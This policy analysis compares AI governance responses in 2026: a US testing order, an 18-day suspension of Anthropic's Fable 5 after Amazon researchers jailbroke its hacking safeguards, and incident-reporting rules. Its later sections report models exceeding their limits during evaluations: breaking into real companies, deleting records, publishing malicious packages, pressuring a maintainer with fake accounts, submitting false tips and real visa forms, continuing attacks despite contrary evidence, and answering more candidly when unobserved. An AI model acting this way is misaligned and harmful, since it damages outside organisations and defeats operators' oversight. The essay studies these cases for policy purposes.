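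SB 53 imposes a small burden compared with the harm from a disaster that kills 50 people, because large developers were already publishing much of what it requires. The burden may be too small to change the behaviour of a company that does not want to comply. The EU's duties cost more, especially the outside evaluations, but the companies subject to them spend far more on training. China's tests seem disproportionate to safety risks, because a small company's chatbot has to pass the same political questions as a frontier model.

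All three governments acted before any AI catastrophe, whereas the drug and transport laws all came after disasters in their fields. Acting early did not guarantee that the rules would work when needed. SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI's models broke out, and it did not even require a report of the incident.

California will also be slow to fix mistakes in its law. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, so most changes need a new act. The state passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Moses adds that a California bill normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, about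 eighteen months after the hack. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of Parliament, and Chinese regulators can rewrite their test standards even more easily, though outsiders have little say in what they test for.

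## June 2026: a testing order and a suspension over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government acted twice to address the danger that AI models could help people break into computers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary tests. On 12 June, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide. Both actions came from the same government and addressed the same hazard, so they are easier to compare than laws from different countries or decades.

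### What Mythos could do

The testing order and the suspension both followed from Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source programs that human experts had studied for decades, and combine several flaws into a working attack by itself. Combining flaws matters because one flaw often gets an attacker only part of the way. For example, one might let an intruder run a program on a computer, and a second might give that program an administrator's powers.

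By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). These totals don't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used in practice, but they show why defenders wanted a head start. An attacker may need only one flaw, and 62 of the severe ones would still have been open if defenders had fixed 99% of them.

Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could repair their own software first. It added about 40 more after consulting US security agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response, largely because officials feared attacks on the financial system.

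Officials also worried about who had access. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic told them the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released a public version.

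### The order and its secret framework

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies down and let China catch up. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead. Days earlier, however, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had urged him to make testing mandatory.

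Twelve days later Trump signed an executive order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main reported change cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

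The shorter period also reduces the number of models that reviewers must examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three months in which companies released six models. At that pace, reviewers would be examining six models at any time if they had 90 days for each, and two if they had 30. But with 30 days, they would have less time to find problems.

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. The order, as published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to protect their systems, hire more security specialists and help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. These measures would be useful whichever country's model found the flaws. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not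 specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

The disclaimer of licensing means only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the power to control exports.

Officials finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmarks and the threshold secret, but not the framework itself. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the White House had not explained what it would measure or how it would report the results. A meeting with the leading companies, covered in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified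 Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), produced no announced agreements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of test tasks would help developers train models to do well on them, or badly to stay below the threshold, and it could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends having the tests assessed by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners"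 that get early access. Both changes seem possible without revealing the test tasks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards meant to block help with hacking and sensitive biology. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model like this, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

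According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

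Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to contact Bessent. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan, whose sources were familiar with Amazon. They add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

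The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access without government approval. Simon Willison, a programmer whose automated check ran about every minute, lost access to Fable at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*).

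The letter restricted foreigners, but it cut off everyone because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute explains that people sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Under export rules, a company also "exports" a technology when it shows it to a foreign national, even in an office in San Francisco, and some of Anthropic's own staff were foreign nationals.

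The two sides disagree about most of what happened that day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Axios reported both accounts, citing mostly unnamed sources.

| | Administration officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
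| Warning | Officials spent hours on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model | The call gave a deadline but no details of the threat |
| Response | The company brushed off the concern | The company never refused to fix anything and replied within 15 minutes |

Sacks also wrote, under his own name, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", the Miami Herald reported. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that considered the jailbreak trivial might have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to repair it.

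The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites reports, based on anonymous sources, of concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Such concern would help explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which was available only to trusted users and did not rely on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

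### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested its claim that the finding was minor by giving the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, Amazon's technique gave an attacker almost nothing that other models did not already offer.

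This is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what they could have obtained with more time. Even if the material they obtained was available elsewhere, the same technique could still expose abilities that are not. The better test is to use the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test in detail.

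Anthropic had an interest in the answer. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report seemed to justify. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that people defending their own systems ask every day. Her opinion carries more weight than the company's, though she had heard about the matter through Anthropic. The government has not published a technical case for the opposite view.

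### Whether the government asked its own testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal office for testing frontier models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence on the decision. The article attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

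Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said this was CAISI's job, but he did not say what CAISI had found. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. His testimony is compatible with Transformer's account if officials knew about CAISI's work but did not rely on it.

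CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. UK AISI has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. If American companies keep releasing six frontier models every three months, CAISI's budget comes to about $625,000 per model, and the office also has to test foreign models and do research. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. No company or agency has to follow its advice.

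A bill that the House science committee considered in June would make CAISI permanent and raise its budget to $20 million. An earlier draft of a larger bill proposed $100 million. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should have the leading role in evaluation, which the June order gives to the NSA. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but an intelligence agency is less likely to explain its conclusions to the public.

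### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

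Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests and answers. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI found even the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see what finding justified the suspension.

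Anthropic's other response was to propose a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily people can find out about it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, since it did not involve elaborate prompting. A useful scale therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, which the proposal did not yet include. Multiplying them would make sense in principle, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm, however easy it is to use. If each score ran from 0 to 1, multiplying scores of 0.05, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 would give about 0.008, while averaging them would give about 0.51 and make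 the jailbreak look moderately serious.

### The case for acting fast

Officials might have had good reason to act on the first evening even if the jailbreak was not serious. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. The warning came from a company with skilled researchers and a large financial stake in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also sells competing models. Waiting also risked irreversible harm, such as a successful attack on a bank, while officials could restore access later.

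Suppose, for illustration, that the suspension cost customers and Anthropic $20 million a day and a serious jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage a day. Suspending the model would then be worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak was serious exceeded 2% (20 million ÷ 1 billion). An official who put that chance at 20% on 12 June would have been right to suspend the model before knowing more.

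The same reasoning limits how long the suspension should last. Suppose testers find that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, a result that is 90% likely if the jailbreak is minor and 5% likely if it is serious. The chance that it is serious falls from 20% to about 1.4% (0.01 ÷ 0.73), and the suspension is no longer justified. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already made this comparison for the abilities shown in the report. The government had good reason not to rely on the company's statement, but its own testers could probably have repeated the comparison within days, while talks continued for more than two weeks.

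The suspension also took Mythos away from companies and allied governments that had been using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, a loss this calculation does not include. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate who warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". A faster and narrower measure would have been to suspend Fable, leave Mythos with its vetted users, and give CAISI a few days to report.

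### What a better process would look like

On 26 May, after Trump cancelled the first signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that opponents of an orderly process were choosing rules that would be "indiscriminate and panicked later". The suspension came 17 days after the warning and fits their prediction well, but their remedy might not have prevented it. Trump had signed the order by then, and although the framework did not exist yet, Anthropic had already given the government the kind of preview the order describes. Officials and the company had not agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. The order does not settle this, because its benchmarks measure a model's capabilities rather than the strength of its safeguards.

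Sacks had opposed the draft order partly because it might lead to licensing, but he defended the directive, which required a licence. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The government later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter to Anthropic had a very weak legal basis, because Congress did not design export controls for services that people use over the internet.

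In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should instead make vetting mandatory and open. Third Way, the centrist think tank that published the memo, wants an independent review to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. Any block would be temporary and reversible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable but remained available. That comparison relies on an article about programming, not a security test, and an official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. The complaint about unequal treatment is still reasonable, because the government has never published what the bar is.

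Mandatory vetting would face the same problem that caused the dispute over Fable. Experts generally think that people can jailbreak every current model in some way, so a reviewer who demanded perfect safeguards would approve nothing. The reviewer would instead have to decide how much effort a jailbreak should require and how much harm it may permit. Sexton also acknowledges that agencies can take years over decisions while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could misuse a power to block releases. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them.

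The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on such auditors. The bill has support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties increase with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
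|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Public safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

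The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. That would avoid the mistake Congress made with pilots' flight hours. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties in the same areas, and its sponsors name California's SB 53 among the laws they have in mind.

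The bill's emergency powers are the part most relevant to Fable. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. The order would have to state the reasons for the suspension and what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

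Fable would probably not have met this standard if Anthropic's tests were right, because the definition counts only help that is not otherwise publicly available. But the bill also allows a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. A secretary who believed Amazon's warning could have suspended Fable for longer than the actual 18 days. Compared with the actual suspension, the bill would improve the reasons, the conditions and the right to a hearing. Sexton notes that the bill also does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released to the public.

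Congress has not passed it. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Some critics think all of these proposals put the effort in the wrong place. In a Fortune essay, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues that oversight should concentrate on what AI systems do after release. He compares this to criminal law, which punishes people for what they do even though everyone is capable of crime. He also argues that testers can't anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica would keep tests before release as a baseline and add continuous independent assessment, with protection for companies that report problems in good faith.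 He co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models using people's judgments of their answers, so a rule requiring continuous assessment could bring it business.

The Fable case supports part of his argument. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch did not reveal Amazon's technique, which outside researchers found within two days. This is not surprising, since a million people using a model for ten minutes each amounts to about 167,000 hours of use. However, the comparison with crime fails for rare disasters. A criminal acts in one place at a time and can go to prison afterwards, but thousands of people could use the same jailbroken model at once, and punishing the developer would not restore a damaged power grid. The early tests of Mythos also gave companies the chance to repair thousands of flaws before the public could use such a model, a chance they would not have had under a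 system that waited for harmful behaviour.

### How the two actions compare

The order is evaluation-driven, while the suspension was incident-driven in that one prominent failure set its timing and content. But nobody had been hurt, and testers at Amazon had found the jailbreak through the kind of red-teaming that evaluation-driven rules encourage. Officials had no standard, set in advance, for how to respond to such a result.

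The order addresses a well-documented hazard, and the work on the government's own defences addresses the weaknesses that attackers exploit, but the order's benchmarks cover only hacking. Just Security reports that two days before the suspension, Amodei had called for mandatory outside tests that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The suspension was much narrower. It dealt with one jailbreak at one company, even though jailbreaks affect the whole industry and Jassy had reportedly raised the broader problem with Bessent.

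A preview of up to 30 days is a small burden compared with the damage that misuse of a model like Mythos could do. It may be too small, since a reckless developer can decline to take part. The suspension was a far heavier burden than the published evidence about the jailbreak justified, although its first few days were defensible, when officials knew little.

Both actions came before any known disaster, and the suspension came before anyone had shown that the jailbreak caused harm. Acting that early was the suspension's main strength. Regulators took years to act on warnings about pilots' fatigue. The order was slower, since officials did not finish the framework until August, although Mythos had appeared in April. By then, Fable had been released, withdrawn and released again, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems.

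The government corrected the suspension in 18 days, much faster than Congress has corrected any of its drug or aviation laws. But it negotiated privately and never published a finding that others could learn from. The order's secret threshold is also easy to change, but a future president could cancel the order, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI safety in 2025. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't volunteer for review. That gives developers a strong reason to take part, but they still don't know which test results would lead the government to withdraw a model.

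## Models that broke into real systems in 2026, and the reporting mandate

The Amazon researchers who found the Fable jailbreak were trying to get past its safeguards, but nobody was trying to misuse a model in a series of incidents that came to light from July 2026. Developers and their contractors were mostly testing how well models could hack, and some of the models attacked real organisations during this work. Evaluation-driven rules depend on such testing, and the incidents it caused led to new demands on developers.

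### The break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left it connected.

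| Model | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used one system's login details to reach a security company's database |
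| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked a real target after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |

In July Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had done the most damage. It later found Mythos 5's behaviour more worrying and changed its explanation. It had first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in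 the original run, but it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

A rule requiring sealed test environments would solve the problem if the only fault was an open connection, but if the models are also reckless, they could be dangerous in other settings. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, and it found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth. But in a new test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate all four cases.

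An ordinary incident record would probably have missed these cases. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, that had led to a break-in. That search missed the fourth case, which staff found while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

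UK AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the malicious package it had published, the model only sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have had real consequences. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also ran two newer models through a simulation of that case. They took harmful actions much less often, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore does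 not show how they would behave on real systems.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Most of the reported break-ins did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

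### The visa applications

Anthropic contacted the US State Department on 8 October about visa applications that one of its models had submitted through the department's website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

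Anthropic disclosed another case at about the same time. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false one. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes, but neither this case nor the visa applications did damage comparable to the break-ins.

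### From a voluntary accord to a reporting mandate

The Hugging Face hack had already led members of both parties in Congress to propose a law. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The White House chose a gentler approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

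Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the concern about unintended access to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Senate opponents blocked a bill for mandatory review the same day.

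In early October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders responded to the visa applications on 9 October in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It called this "not optional", but did not define an incident, name a law giving it the power to demand this, or set a penalty.

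A week later, at the task force's first formal meeting on 15 October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, got the job of building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

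The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes behaviour caused by an outside attacker, so a jailbreak like the one Amazon found would not normally count. The agencies also covered near misses and asked companies to keep secure logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

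This definition fits the visa applications well, but it may not fit the break-ins as well. Anthropic had told its models to attack something without telling them which systems were off limits, and had left the connection open by mistake. A company could argue that such a model followed its instructions and bypassed no controls. The agencies could prevent that argument by stating that an attack on a real outside system always meets the definition.

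Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. According to Reuters, companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

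In October, the administration also withdrew its request that American developers not share new models with UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Nothing published shows that the incidents caused the reversal, but the change will make it easier for UK AISI, which discovered one of the most revealing cases, to test unreleased models.

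### What the law already required

Neither the accord nor the October statement is a law, and Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such break-ins. State laws don't clearly require it either. California's law defines an incident narrowly, and no known break-in has clearly met that definition. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially the same definition.

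Criminal law is also poorly suited to these cases. A jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had intentionally gained access to other people's computers. When a model breaks into a company during a test, it is hard to identify a person who intended the break-in.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count is not binding.

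Even when companies report an incident, no one is required to investigate independently what went wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent cases from companies, their victims, government testers and outside researchers, not through the reporting laws. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope. By contrast, the NTSB investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to.

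### Why visa forms brought a mandate

Governments' responses were not proportionate to the damage. The break-ins exposed data and deleted records but led only to a voluntary accord, while the mandate resulted from 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed.

One possible reason is that the US government was now a victim. The task force's statement referred to the "fraudulent use of government and other systems" and to the government's duty to protect its own systems. The Australian case involved an actual breach of a government website and was public knowledge before the accord, yet it did not lead Washington to make reporting compulsory. If the victim's identity explains the difference, it mattered that the government was American.

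The growing number of incidents is a weaker explanation. It may well have put pressure on the administration to act, as Curi and colleagues suggest. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by the end of September, when Trump chose self-regulation, and the number of cases had grown only slightly ten days later.

The accord and the task force had changed the situation more. Until October, no federal body had the specific job of responding to AI incidents. Once the task force existed, its leaders had a reason to show that it could act, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order to report as its first "action". Anthropic had also just agreed to prevent its models from accessing systems in unintended ways. The applications predated that agreement, but their disclosure ten days after the signing made self-policing appear to have failed the first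 time it was tested.

Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have affected the statement's tone, but the demand applied to every company. The new task force and the choice of victim together best explain the sequence of events. We can't tell from one case which mattered more, because both changed within days of each other.

The mandate also differs less from the voluntary accord than its name suggests, since neither carries a penalty. But companies had seen the government take Fable and Mythos offline in June with a single letter. A developer might reasonably expect similar treatment if it hid an incident, even though the task force has not threatened this. That possibility could make the mandate effective, but, like the suspension, it leaves companies unsure of the consequences.

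### Two pauses by the companies

OpenAI voluntarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says no incident prompted the delay. But Anthropic had spent much of the autumn explaining what its models had done, so the earlier incidents probably had some influence.

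OpenAI's pause was easier to judge than Anthropic's delay because it responded to a particular fault. Outsiders can ask whether a research model could still get online, and the company could in principle show them. Anthropic's delay has a broader purpose, which could include fixing faults that have not yet caused an incident. But six more weeks do not by themselves show that a model is safe to train, so the delay's value depends mainly on what Anthropic's staff fix in the meantime.

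A pause after an incident also comes too late for anyone the incident harmed. OpenAI may have had a chance to act earlier. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's leaders dismissed insiders' safety concerns months before the first hacks. If that report is right, OpenAI repeated the nuclear industry's mistake with Davis-Besse, and a better test would not have helped unless someone had been required to act on the result.

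### Whether the responses fit the danger

The mandate addresses a real problem, since Google and OpenAI both took weeks to tell the people who needed to know. But a duty to report does little about incidents that nobody has found. The false murder tip dates from 18 July, but Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. An order to report immediately would have shortened only the delay after detection, saving perhaps a week or two out of about eleven weeks.

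The task force has not told companies to search for incidents, and searching now carries a risk. Anthropic received a public reprimand for cases it had found and reported itself. A company that never checked its records would have had nothing to report or apologise for. Hoefer worries that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Requiring companies to search their test records regularly, and giving some protection to those that promptly report what they find, would address both problems. That protection should not cover claims by people the company's model harmed.

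The mandate also relies on a company to notify the government. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend to openly available models and to the agents people build with them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can run on their own computer could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might find out after everyone else.

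The voluntary guidance is better targeted than the mandate because it covers near misses and recommends that companies find the cause. It resembles INPO's practice of spreading lessons from minor faults at nuclear plants, though INPO's members have stronger reasons to cooperate. The accord's outside auditors could play a similar role if the standards are strict and companies can't replace an auditor for criticizing them.

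Reporting and auditing cost very little compared with training a frontier model, so the burden is probably too light. The exception is the phrase "incidents involving their models", which is vague enough to cover anything from a break-in at a bank to a rude answer. If a company reported everything, the serious cases would be hard to find.

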